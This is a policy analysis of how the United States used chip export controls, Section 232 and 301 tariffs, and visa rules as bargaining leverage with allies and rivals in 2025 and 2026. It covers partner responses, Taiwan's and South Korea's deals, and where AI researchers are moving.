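BIS presumes it will approve applications for the UAE but decides case by case for the first five countries. It considers how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A government can therefore improve its companies' chances of approval by tightening its export controls.

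BIS will also monitor whether countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA. Its threat of import restrictions or Entity List designations gives governments a reason to act. The threat would be more effective if BIS explained what counts as tolerating evasion, because a country that inspects some data centres and misses others cannot tell whether it has done enough.

Singapore responded quickly, with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong saying on 17 November that his government could help American officials inspect companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He stressed that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to evade those controls. He argued that trade figures exaggerate the problem. Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its revenue in Singapore, but only 1 per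 cent of its chips were in use there in 2025, because most go straight to buyers elsewhere. American and Singaporean officials have since agreed to work out how legitimate users can keep access to the chips.

Malaysia told its data centres to comply but asked Washington for evidence. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government would pass the requirements to all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had clarified them. He said the government had not received proof that tenants had illegally re-exported chips and could not "simply accuse" them. Data centres will also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

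Malaysia's experience may discourage other governments from tightening their own chip rules early. In July 2025, while facing a 25 per cent American tariff, it began requiring permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country, as Ying Xian Wong reports in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. An analyst she quoted saw this as an effort to avoid American export controls. Washington was already drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand*. The permits may have helped delay those controls but did not prevent them, and they did little about Chinese companies renting chips inside Malaysia.

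Thailand and Indonesia need to do more to get easier treatment. Thailand has not fully implemented its export control system, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws, according to an expert quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. In Israel, chip designers that BIS has not already approved will face immediate disruption to manufacturing, Holland & Knight warns.

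### What the United States received and how partners are hedging

The United States has gained most from partners' controls on chipmaking equipment. Dutch controls have kept EUV machines out of China, and SMIC still cannot make chips as advanced as TSMC's. The Netherlands and Japan could already buy AI chips, so Washington won their cooperation mainly through pressure and shared security concerns. The Gulf deals brought military cooperation, promises of investment and a reported break between G42 and China. These gains are valuable if they last, but they are harder to measure and may owe less to chip access than they seem to.

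Partners show little sign of replacing American chips with Chinese ones. ServerNews reports that Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE while the country was waiting for American approval, but the UAE kept pursuing Nvidia's. Huawei also has few chips to export because it cannot make enough for China. A government that threatened to switch would therefore struggle to do so on a large scale, at least for now.

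Southeast Asian governments have hedged by welcoming data-centre investment from both the United States and China. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore quoted by CNA, says this "dual-stack" approach makes them look to each side like friends of its rival. The November rule makes that position harder to maintain. Some Malaysian projects had stalled even before BIS issued it, and an adviser to AI companies expects new projects with Chinese links to face months of delay.

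National computing programmes offer only limited independence. In the data that Richardson and colleagues collected up to 2024, domestic companies operated 19 per cent of AI-related data-centre investment outside the United States, about a third of the share that American companies operated. They may run more now, and a quarter of the investment had no identifiable operator. But a domestic operator usually still needs chips from an American designer. Under the November rule, a Malaysian telecoms company or a Singaporean research institute must wait for a licence to buy AI chips, while an American cloud company can import them without one and rent them to the same users.

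## Tariffs as pressure for chip investment

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, according to a December 2025 BIS finding reported in Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). The Trump administration has tried to raise that share by threatening tariffs on foreign chips and other goods, and by offering lower rates to governments whose companies build factories in America. How seriously those governments take the threat depends partly on which law the president uses.

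### The legal routes to a tariff

A president can impose tariffs only if Congress has delegated that power by law. Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) for his broadest tariffs of 2025. He only had to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, without any investigation or hearing, and he could change the rate at will. In April 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 per cent, and to 125 per cent the next day.

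The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) ended this practice on 20 February. The justices held, six to three, that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to tax them. They noted that Congress mentions duties explicitly when it delegates tariff powers, and that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that the ruling might not constrain presidents much, because other laws could justify most of the same tariffs. Trump immediately imposed a temporary surcharge under one of them, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows at most 15 per cent for 150 days. CSIS's *Section 232 Explained* gives its end date as 24 July. For lasting tariffs the administration has relied on two other laws:

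| | Section 232 | Section 301 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | The Commerce Secretary finds that imports of a product threaten national security | The US Trade Representative (USTR) finds that a foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is unfair in certain other ways and burdens American commerce |
| Time before a tariff | Up to 375 days: 270 for the report, 90 for the president's decision and 15 to carry it out | Varies; up to a year for the findings of November 2026 |
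| Maximum rate | None | None |
| Changing the rate later | The president can raise it without a new investigation | USTR can raise it after consulting interested parties and must report its reasons to Congress |

The security finding under Section 232 is not much of an obstacle. The second Trump administration had completed nine investigations by September 2026 and found a threat in all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). The process can also be much quicker than the legal maximum. The first Trump administration took 338 days from the start of its steel investigation to the tariff (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For copper in 2025, the process took 144 days, from 10 March to 1 August.

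After that, the president has great freedom. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) describes how an appeals court let Trump double the tariff on Turkish steel five months after he first imposed it. The same court let him extend the steel tariffs to nails and staples, which the Commerce Department had not investigated. His 2025 tariffs on cars relied on an investigation that had ended six years earlier.

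Section 301 involves more procedure. USTR generally has to request talks with the foreign government, and it must hold a hearing if an interested party asks for one. The tariffs lapse after four years unless an American industry that benefits asks to keep them. Courts can also review USTR's reasoning more closely than a president's decision under Section 232. Still, USTR opened an investigation into forced labour in March 2026 and by July had imposed tariffs on 60 economies.

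Without IEEPA, Trump can no longer threaten any country with tariffs over any dispute and act within days, unless officials have already done the groundwork. But a tariff based on an investigation is less likely to be struck down in court, so American threats are probably more durable.

Neither law makes it easier for a president to promise restraint. After 2018 many countries accepted quotas on their steel and aluminium in place of Trump's tariffs. In February 2025 Trump ended those arrangements and imposed 25 per cent tariffs, which he later raised to 50. In the bargaining model described earlier, the freedom to raise a tariff increases both p, the chance of harm after a refusal, and q, the chance of harm after a concession.

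### A wider chip tariff held in reserve

BIS began investigating chip imports under Section 232 in April 2025. Its report led to the 25 per cent tariff of 14 January 2026, through which Washington collects its share of H200 sales to China. Trump also told officials to negotiate with supplier countries. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), he might impose broader tariffs "in the near future", with an offset programme to reward companies that manufacture in America.

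The existing tariff is narrow. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* explains that it covers chips with a total processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500, or of 20,800 to 21,100, if their memory bandwidth also falls within set limits. Nvidia's H200 is in the first range, but the newer B200 is above both. Covered chips are exempt if they go to large American data centres, start-ups, research or government, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China.

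The broader tariff remains a threat. Section 232 allows 180 days for negotiations, which ran out in mid-July, and then requires the president to take whatever other action he considers necessary. But the law sets no deadline for that action, so he can maintain the threat for years. Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that officials were due to review the data-centre exemption by 1 July but had published nothing by late August.

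Under the plan Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in September, "if you build here, you don't pay", and companies that do not build should expect tariffs. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials were considering separate rates and quotas for each country, and duties on products containing chips, such as laptops and data-centre servers. Chipmakers therefore know what Washington wants, but not how much investment will be enough or when the tariff would start.

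### Taiwan's quota

Taiwan negotiated its terms before any broad chip tariff existed. On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump announced the narrow chip tariff, Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum through their unofficial representative offices. Taiwanese companies would directly invest at least $250 billion in new American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20.

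For chips, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* sets out a quota tied to new American factories:

- During the approved construction period, a company can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties.
- After completion, it can import up to 1.5 times the new capacity without paying them.

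Taiwan's cabinet says imports above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15 per cent, with no other tariffs added, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. If Washington sets a lower general rate for chips, Taiwan would get that rate instead.

Suppose a company sells 60,000 wafers of chips a month in the United States and builds a factory there with a capacity of 20,000. During construction its quota is

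2.5 × 20,000 = 50,000 wafers a month

and after completion it is

1.5 × 20,000 = 30,000 wafers a month

If the factory sells everything it makes in the United States, the company's supply would then be as follows:

| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | 0 | 20,000 |
| Imported duty-free | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Imported at up to 15 per cent | 10,000 | 10,000 |

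The quota falls by exactly as much as the factory produces, so the untaxed supply is 2.5 times the factory's capacity in both periods. To avoid the tariff completely, the company would need a capacity of

60,000 ÷ 2.5 = 24,000 wafers a month

or 40 per cent of its American sales. The formula thus rewards companies for moving a large part of their production for the American market, but not all of it.

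If each wafer is worth $20,000 (an invented figure), a 15 per cent tariff on all 60,000 would cost the company $180 million a month. During construction it would pay the tariff on only 10,000 wafers, or $30 million, saving $150 million a month. Washington has not imposed the broader tariff, so Taiwan's deal saves the company nothing for now, but it would reduce the cost if the tariff were imposed.

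The two sides added an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in February, which Taiwan's government had to submit to its legislature. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirms that the 15 per cent rate includes ordinary import duties. Taiwan also agreed to remove or reduce 99 per cent of its tariff barriers and planned to make $84.8 billion of purchases from 2025 to 2029, more than half of it liquefied natural gas and crude oil.

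TSMC is investing $265 billion in American factories, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. That exceeds the $250 billion that Taiwan promised for all its companies, so it is unclear how much of the promised investment goes beyond what companies already planned. Tariffs may have enlarged or sped up TSMC's American expansion, but they did not start it. The company was already expanding in the United States before Trump returned to office, and the Biden administration awarded it $6.6 billion in grants in late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

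### The November 2026 findings

While the broad chip tariff was pending, USTR used Section 301 to rebuild most of the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. In March it opened investigations into "structural excess capacity" in 16 economies. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* explains that USTR uses this term for capacity that government policy keeps above what market conditions would produce. On 25 November USTR made findings against 14 of the economies, all except Mexico and Norway. It named semiconductors as a problem sector in China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

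Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed rates, most of which are upper limits:

| Economy | Proposed tariff | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Japan, Switzerland | 15% | 20% if commitments prove unsatisfactory |
| South Korea, Taiwan | 15% | 25% if commitments prove unsatisfactory |
| Bangladesh | 18% | 20% if commitments prove unsatisfactory |
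| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 18% | 25% if commitments prove unsatisfactory |
| China | 20% | 40% if commitments prove unsatisfactory |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% with a trade agreement |
| India | 25% | 17% with a trade agreement |
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% with a trade agreement |

These rates include the forced-labour tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent that importers have paid since July. Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026) therefore calculates an increase of only 2.5 to 8 percentage points for most of the 14. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* shows that most economies would return to roughly the rates they faced before the ruling. Singapore's rate would double to 20 per cent unless it made a deal, even though it had signed the San Francisco Declaration on technology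 cooperation ten days earlier.

USTR is accepting comments until 5 January 2027 and will begin a hearing on 25 January. It must announce its final decision by 11 March, and would normally put the tariffs into effect within 30 days. It may have issued 14 separate notices, each with its own evidence, to protect the tariffs in court. Importers are already challenging the forced-labour tariffs, partly because USTR made no findings about individual countries.

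### South Korea's pledge and the threat of 25 per cent

South Korea thought it had settled its tariff rate in autumn 2025, when its president reached an agreement with the US president. South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington lowered the tariff on South Korean goods from 25 to 15 per cent. Washington also promised terms on chips "no less favourable" than those it gave competitors with comparable volumes of chip trade.

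*South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) explains that this promise gives Korean companies parity rather than an exemption. It prevents Washington from singling them out, but not from taxing every country's chips. Parity may also be worth less to them than to TSMC. If Washington offered Korean companies the Taiwanese formula, their duty-free quotas would depend on how much they built in America. According to an analysis published in Seoul and cited by Stan, Samsung and SK Hynix would need to invest about six and a half times more in America to match TSMC. By September the Korean government had confirmed that chip factories were part of its talks with Washington.

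The November findings increased the pressure. USTR proposed keeping Korea's tariff at 15 per cent, but considering a rate of up to 25 per cent if it judged Korea's commitments unsatisfactory. It objected to government support for new chip factories, including Korea's plan to spend $530 billion on the industry over 20 years. Korean companies already have more than 70 per cent of the world market for working memory (DRAM). USTR argued that continued expansion could create a glut and keep out competitors, and that such concentrated supply could become a "chokepoint" if a disaster halted production.

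The chokepoint argument is stronger than the prediction of a glut because it holds even if demand stays high. A glut is also harder to reconcile with the current market. An AI-driven boom in chip sales helped raise Korea's trade surplus with the United States to $102.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026, from $49.5 billion in all of 2025. USTR accepts that demand may remain high but warns that new factories could still produce too much. The US government is also encouraging companies to build chip factories, so its disagreement with Seoul is partly about where the factories should be built.

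A senior South Korean trade official said many of the American arguments were "illogical or don't apply", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. The official denied that Korea's industrial policy aims to create a surplus of chips, and said the government was not considering any abrupt change. The government still plans four new chip factories at home. It expects to keep the 15 per cent tariff rate, and points to Korea's growing purchases of American energy and a large Boeing order by Korean Air.

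Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion* notes that the alternative rates for Japan and the European Union are 5 percentage points lower than Korea's, and that USTR did not explain the difference. USTR also did not define "unsatisfactory". Korea therefore cannot tell whether it would have to invest its $350 billion faster, add chip factories to the plan or cut back its expansion at home.

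### Why the tariffs spare AI hardware

The tariff threat against Korea is about chips, but USTR proposes to exempt them. A 25 per cent tariff would apply to other Korean goods, hurting manufacturers with no part in the dispute. Mint reports that servers, storage, smartphones, personal computers and most chipmaking equipment would also be exempt. Printers, lithium-ion batteries and some parts for chip-testing machines are among the goods not exempt. China's technology goods get less generous treatment, with a tariff of up to 10 per cent.

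The exemptions protect the American data-centre boom. The United States cannot yet make most of the chips it needs, so a tariff would mainly raise the price that American companies pay for imports. Suppose a company has $10 billion to spend on servers, and a 25 per cent tariff raises their price by the full amount. Its money would then buy hardware worth

$10 billion ÷ 1.25 = $8 billion

before the tariff, or 20 per cent less computing power. Its competitors abroad would not pay the tariff. Washington would be restricting its own developers' compute while using export controls to restrict China's. Technology companies have made a similar objection, warning officials that chip tariffs could end American hopes of dominating AI.

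A tariff might still bring a net benefit in the long run if it led to enough new factories, but the costs would come first. SK Hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, and does not expect mass production there until the second half of 2029. Tariffs on chipmaking equipment would work against the policy, since TSMC needs imported ASML machines for its American factories.

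The exemptions also weaken the threat of a broad chip tariff. Trump's emergency tariffs had similar exemptions for technology, so chipmakers have seen the administration spare them repeatedly. A supplier as dominant as TSMC might also pass much of a tariff on to American customers who have no alternative supplier. Taiwan has more reason to worry about its other exports and about losing Washington's goodwill, on which its security partly depends. But chips and other technology products make up over 70 per cent of its exports to the United States, so even a small chance of a broad tariff is a serious risk.

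### What the tariffs have gained

Washington has obtained very large pledges, but they are not all for chips and much of the money is still only planned:

| Partner | Pledge | Projects named so far |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $250 billion of investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees | TSMC's $265 billion expansion, which began before the deal |
| South Korea | $350 billion | A gas power plant in Texas, eight nuclear reactors and a gas export project in Alaska, all under negotiation |
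| Japan | $550 billion | A $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio, the first on the U.S. Department of Commerce's list |

The two Korean projects with published prices, the Texas plant at $22.3 billion and the Alaska project at $44 billion, add up to $66.3 billion. Even if Korea paid for both entirely, that would be

66.3 ÷ 350 ≈ 19 per cent

of its pledge, with no chip factory included. The power plants could help to supply data centres, but they do not reduce American dependence on Korean memory.

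American export controls may also have deterred a domestic chip investment larger than any of these energy projects with a published price. Solidigm, a subsidiary of SK Hynix, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York for flash memory, which stores data. According to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026), it dropped the plan after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its factory in Dalian, China. Falling expectations for the memory market or other commercial factors may have contributed. Still, a company can hardly plan a large American investment around a tariff discount if another American rule threatens the business that would help pay for it.

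The tariffs have probably had little effect on the cost of AI hardware so far because of the exemptions. Taiwanese chip companies told UDN that last year's tariffs made little difference to them. They ship most chips to assembly plants, and the customers who import the finished products into the United States bear the cost. That would change if Washington extended the chip tariff to servers.

Washington has sent allied governments mixed signals about whether it will keep its tariff deals. Taiwan and South Korea kept to their deals even after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that had helped to produce them, and USTR's main proposals respect the 15 per cent ceilings. Taiwan's government says it is confident that the rate will hold, and Korea's industry minister called keeping it "a solid result". But Korea pledged $350 billion in return for that ceiling, and a year later Washington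 is threatening to restore the old 25 per cent rate because of factories that Korea is building at home. If USTR does so in March, other governments with similar deals will have good reason to delay their own investments.

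## Visas, students and AI researchers

Foreign companies that build chip factories in the United States need to send engineers to install the equipment, and American AI laboratories recruit many of their researchers abroad. Control over visas therefore gives Washington another way to threaten rivals and reward partners. But a researcher who cannot enter the United States can work elsewhere, perhaps for the country Washington wants to weaken.

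### The threat to Chinese students in 2025

Washington used student visas as a threat during the rare-earth dispute of May 2025. On 12 May, just after the Geneva talks, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that China had agreed to lift its restrictions on the minerals. About a week later, news reports confirmed that China was keeping the restrictions. According to Axios' *The rare minerals battle behind Rubio's ban on Chinese students*, Trump asked his trade team for ideas, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested targeting Chinese students' visas.

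On 28 May Rubio announced that the United States would begin revoking Chinese students' visas. He mentioned students with ties to the Communist Party and those "studying in critical fields", but did not say whether the rest of the roughly 280,000 Chinese students would keep their visas. The White House press secretary gave espionage as the reason. A senior official told Axios that "everything is a negotiation" and that the decision was about national security, trade and the economy.

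The threat lasted two weeks. The Wire China reported that on 11 June, after the London talks, Trump announced a deal allowing Chinese students to keep attending American colleges.

The visa threat probably contributed little to China's promise in London to license rare-earth exports, since Washington could also offer to ease its restrictions on software and ethane. The threat did affect China's leaders personally, since many of them, including Xi, have sent their children to American universities. But carrying out the threat might also have helped Beijing, which pays to attract Chinese nationals with American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). A Georgetown University study cited by The Wire China found that about 90 per cent of those who earned such doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017.

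In the bargaining model described earlier, this reduces h, the harm the measure does to the target. The measure would have harmed the United States considerably, because Chinese nationals made up almost a quarter of its international students in 2023–24.

The threat gave Washington something to concede with no apparent loss. Trump gave his assurance to Beijing, but students decide for themselves where to study. One incoming Harvard doctoral student told The Wire China that she had been "100 percent" sure she wanted to stay in the United States but would now consider an opportunity in Britain.

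Both governments have since made friendlier offers. In August 2025 Trump said the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to China in September 2026, the month he visited Washington, according to China Daily's *Xi extends invitation to 100,000 young Americans* (2026). Few Americans study there now, and the number in 2024 was less than a tenth of the 2018–19 figure.

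### Worker visas for South Korea and India

Allies mostly want visas so they can make the investments Washington has asked for. On 4 September 2025, immigration agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. According to *South Korea US visa* (Kang, 2026), they detained 475 workers, 317 of them South Korean, in Homeland Security Investigations' largest ever operation at a single workplace.

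The raid exposed a gap in American visa law. No existing category easily fits a technician who comes for a few months to install machines. Companies can apply for investor visas or staff-transfer visas, but Kang reports that these take too much time and money for short assignments. American law provides dedicated work visas for citizens of Canada, Mexico and Australia, but not for South Koreans.

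In talks with South Korean officials after the raid, American officials confirmed that Korean technicians could use short-term business visas to install and repair equipment. The two governments also set up a working group, but a year later it had not produced a separate visa category for technicians.

South Korea's main hope is the Partner with Korea Act, a bill that would create up to 15,000 visas a year for Korean professionals. Members of Congress have introduced versions of it for more than a decade without passing one. *S. Korean Embassy to US woos Trump allies* (Son, 2026) reports that the embassy has lobbied Republicans whose states and districts have Korean factories, as well as Jim Jordan, who chairs the House committee that handles immigration bills. Kim Gunn, a South Korean opposition lawmaker and former diplomat, doubts this will work soon, because these Republicans are close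 to Trump and unlikely to break with him on immigration.

By October 2026 Seoul was using its pledged investment as leverage. South Korea has set aside $150 billion of its $350 billion pledge for shipbuilding. *Korea seeks dedicated US visa quota for shipbuilding workers* (Nam, 2026) reports that the industry ministry told a lawmaker it had asked Washington for a visa quota for shipyard workers as one of the "prerequisites" for carrying out the shipbuilding investment. South Korea also wants ship orders, financial incentives and exemptions from limits on building ships abroad.

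The demand is credible partly because American shipyards need Korean workers to pass on their skills. But by delaying the investment, Seoul risks the higher tariff that USTR has threatened. The ministry has left itself room to compromise by saying that a legal route for the workers matters more than their number.

A shipyard quota would not help SK Hynix staff its memory plant in Indiana. The proposed professional visa might help its engineers, but probably not all the technicians who install machines. Trump can ease the use of existing visas, but only Congress can create a new category. Washington can therefore threaten people's visas within a day but may take years to deliver new ones it has promised.

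India has more at stake in the existing system, since its citizens receive about half of all new approvals for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Yet in their joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States promised more trade in GPUs and left out work visas. Britain offered India a little more in an agreement linked to their 2025 trade deal. Employees whom companies post temporarily from one country to the other can pay social security contributions in only one of them for up to three years. This makes postings cheaper, but it does not give Indian engineers a general right to work in Britain.

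India may still ask Washington for visa terms as part of the trade agreement that would lower its proposed tariff. But the administration is changing the H-1B for domestic reasons, and those changes could undermine any promise it makes.

### What has changed in the H-1B programme

American companies use the H-1B to hire foreign professionals for a few years at a time. The government issues 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Demand usually exceeds this cap, so officials hold a lottery. Universities and some research organisations are exempt from the cap.

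The administration has made or proposed four changes:

| Change | Whom it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment, from September 2025 | Mainly new workers hired from abroad | Extended to 21 September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
| $103,265 fee, proposed in August 2026 | All new petitions under the cap, including for people already in the country | Not final in early October |
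| Weighted selection | Applicants in the lottery | In force |
| Higher minimum wages, proposed in March 2026 | H-1B workers and many applicants for permanent residence | Final rule under White House review in November |

Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B payment by proclamation on 19 September 2025. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*. The payment did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the United States, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

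In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston blocked the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, finding that it was an illegal tax (Accounting Today, *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the case continued, because the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

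On 30 September a judge in California blocked federal agencies from enforcing the payment until they follow the required rulemaking procedure, including public comment. According to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*, the judge also found that the agencies had ignored employers' reliance on the existing system. The administration could fix these faults by starting again, but only Congress could fix a lack of authority to tax.

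The administration has appealed against both rulings. In a third case, the US Chamber of Commerce is challenging a ruling for the government before an appeals court in Washington, so the question may reach the Supreme Court. On 18 September, Trump had extended the payment for another year even though employers did not have to pay it. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that the government intends to collect the money if the orders are lifted.

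The proposed $103,265 fee rests on a different law, which lets the government recover the costs of its immigration services. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) presents the fee as a source of revenue for several departments, including the immigration courts. Mondaq (2026) gives the government's estimate of the revenue as $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly the fee multiplied by the cap:

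85,000 × $103,265 ≈ $8.8 billion

The estimate seems to assume that employers would still fill every place at the new price. Employers made the earlier $100,000 payment for only about 700 petitions, or around $70 million in total. This comparison exaggerates the likely drop in hiring, because most people already in the country were exempt from the earlier payment and a court blocked it after nine months. But it suggests that many employers would forgo a hire rather than pay.

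Under weighted selection, officials enter workers at the highest of four wage levels into the lottery four times and those at the lowest level once. The wage proposal would raise the minimum pay for each level. Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026) reports that the lowest minimum would rise from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay in the occupation, and the highest from the 67th to the 88th.

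These changes should affect AI laboratories less than most employers. Spread over the three years that a first H-1B can last, the proposed fee would cost

$103,265 ÷ 3 ≈ $34,400 a year

or about 9 per cent of a $400,000 salary, but 34 per cent of a $100,000 one (both salaries are illustrative). A rich laboratory can pay that for a leading researcher, who also has a better chance in the weighted lottery. A start-up hiring a new graduate would find it much harder.

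The administration may also make it harder for students to stay after they graduate. It is considering a $100,000 fee for the permits that let foreign graduates work in the United States for up to three years, according to American media reports cited by Mondaq. A separate rule would have required foreign students to apply for an extension after at most four years, which is less time than many doctorates take. A federal judge struck it down on 16 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026).

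### Whether domestic visa rules shift bargaining power

Officials justify the H-1B changes as a way to protect American workers and raise revenue. In September the White House said that registrations from the largest outsourcing companies had fallen 92 per cent since the payment and the weighted lottery took effect, and presented this as a success (Caldwell, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*). The changes are not leverage under the definition used for chip controls, because Washington has not offered to withdraw them in return for a foreign concession.

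The fee could still affect negotiations. The proclamation allows exceptions for workers, companies or industries in the national interest, so Trump could exempt a favoured investor's employees if the fee were reinstated. He could also offer to lower it for partners who dislike it, much as he has traded away recent export controls. But each court defeat weakens such an offer, since a foreign government has no reason to make concessions for relief from a fee that judges have already blocked.

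The changes also make American visas a weaker inducement. Indian engineers and their employers have to plan for a cost that could return after any appeal. Mint reports that the United States approved about 57,000 new H-1B visas for Indians last year, 28 per cent fewer than in fiscal year 2024. If "last year" means fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, almost all of that fall came before the $100,000 payment was introduced.

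Companies that cannot bring in skilled workers may move some of the work abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon studied American multinationals that lost access to H-1B workers when the cap fell in 2004 and in later lotteries. They hired more people at their foreign affiliates, especially in Canada, India and China, though not enough to replace every worker they had wanted to bring in. Her evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of companies because neither the cut in the cap nor the lottery results depended on any one company's plans. However, it covers skilled workers in general, and a frontier AI laboratory may be less willing to spread the few people who know its methods across different countries.

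Recent hiring fits her findings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large H-1B employers that have moved to expand in India, according to The Korea Times. An engineer who joins Google in Bengaluru still works for an American company, so the United States keeps some of the benefit. But it loses tax revenue and the chance that the engineer will later start a company in California.

### Other countries' recruitment of researchers

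China introduced its K visa in October 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the $100,000 payment, although Beijing had planned it earlier. The visa lets young science and technology graduates apply without an employer or other sponsor, enter several times and stay up to 180 days a year, according to El Español's *China endurece las normas* (2026). Those terms suit someone exploring a job or a joint project better than someone who wants to settle.

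China offers established scientists research funding. El Español's *China busca talento extranjero* (2026) describes a state fund that gives foreign researchers up to 6 million yuan (about €750,000) for a three-year project, and up to 1.2 million yuan more for their institution's costs. The lead researcher must work in China for at least six months a year but can keep a post abroad. In June 2026 the government also promised more support for scientists and returnees who start businesses, according to China Daily's *Scientists will get govt help to start business* (2026).

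China has made it harder for its AI experts to leave. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose people by how much their work matters to the country, as well as by rank or employer. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who did not know how many people the restrictions cover.

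The published rules also give officials wide powers. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026, people who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can be banned from leaving China. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

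The travel limits may deny rivals talent in the short term, because a researcher who cannot travel cannot easily take a job in California. But they also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict. Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return for fear of being restricted, which works against the schemes meant to bring them back.

Several American allies are also recruiting researchers. In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million to attract them to Europe, and Britain followed in June with a £54 million fund. In its November budget, Canada set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit researchers and promised H-1B holders a faster immigration route.

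South Korea wants to attract 2,000 leading researchers by 2030 through its K-Tech Pass, which covers fields such as AI and semiconductors. *South Korea eases work visa rules to attract foreign talent* reports that the country has dropped the language requirement and now processes these residence visas in about two weeks. A country can therefore ask the United States for worker visas while competing with it for scientists.

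### Where AI researchers are moving

The United States is attracting far fewer AI researchers than it did a few years ago, though the size of the fall depends on the measure. ThePrint repeats a widely quoted claim from the AI Index 2026 that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017. But the report's research chapter charts net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals alone, and net flow can fall because fewer people come or because more leave.

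The figures from Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, are 12-month rolling averages, so they are probably people per month:

| Country | Net flow of AI authors and inventors, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | +26.0 |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | +2.6 |
| France | +0.1 |
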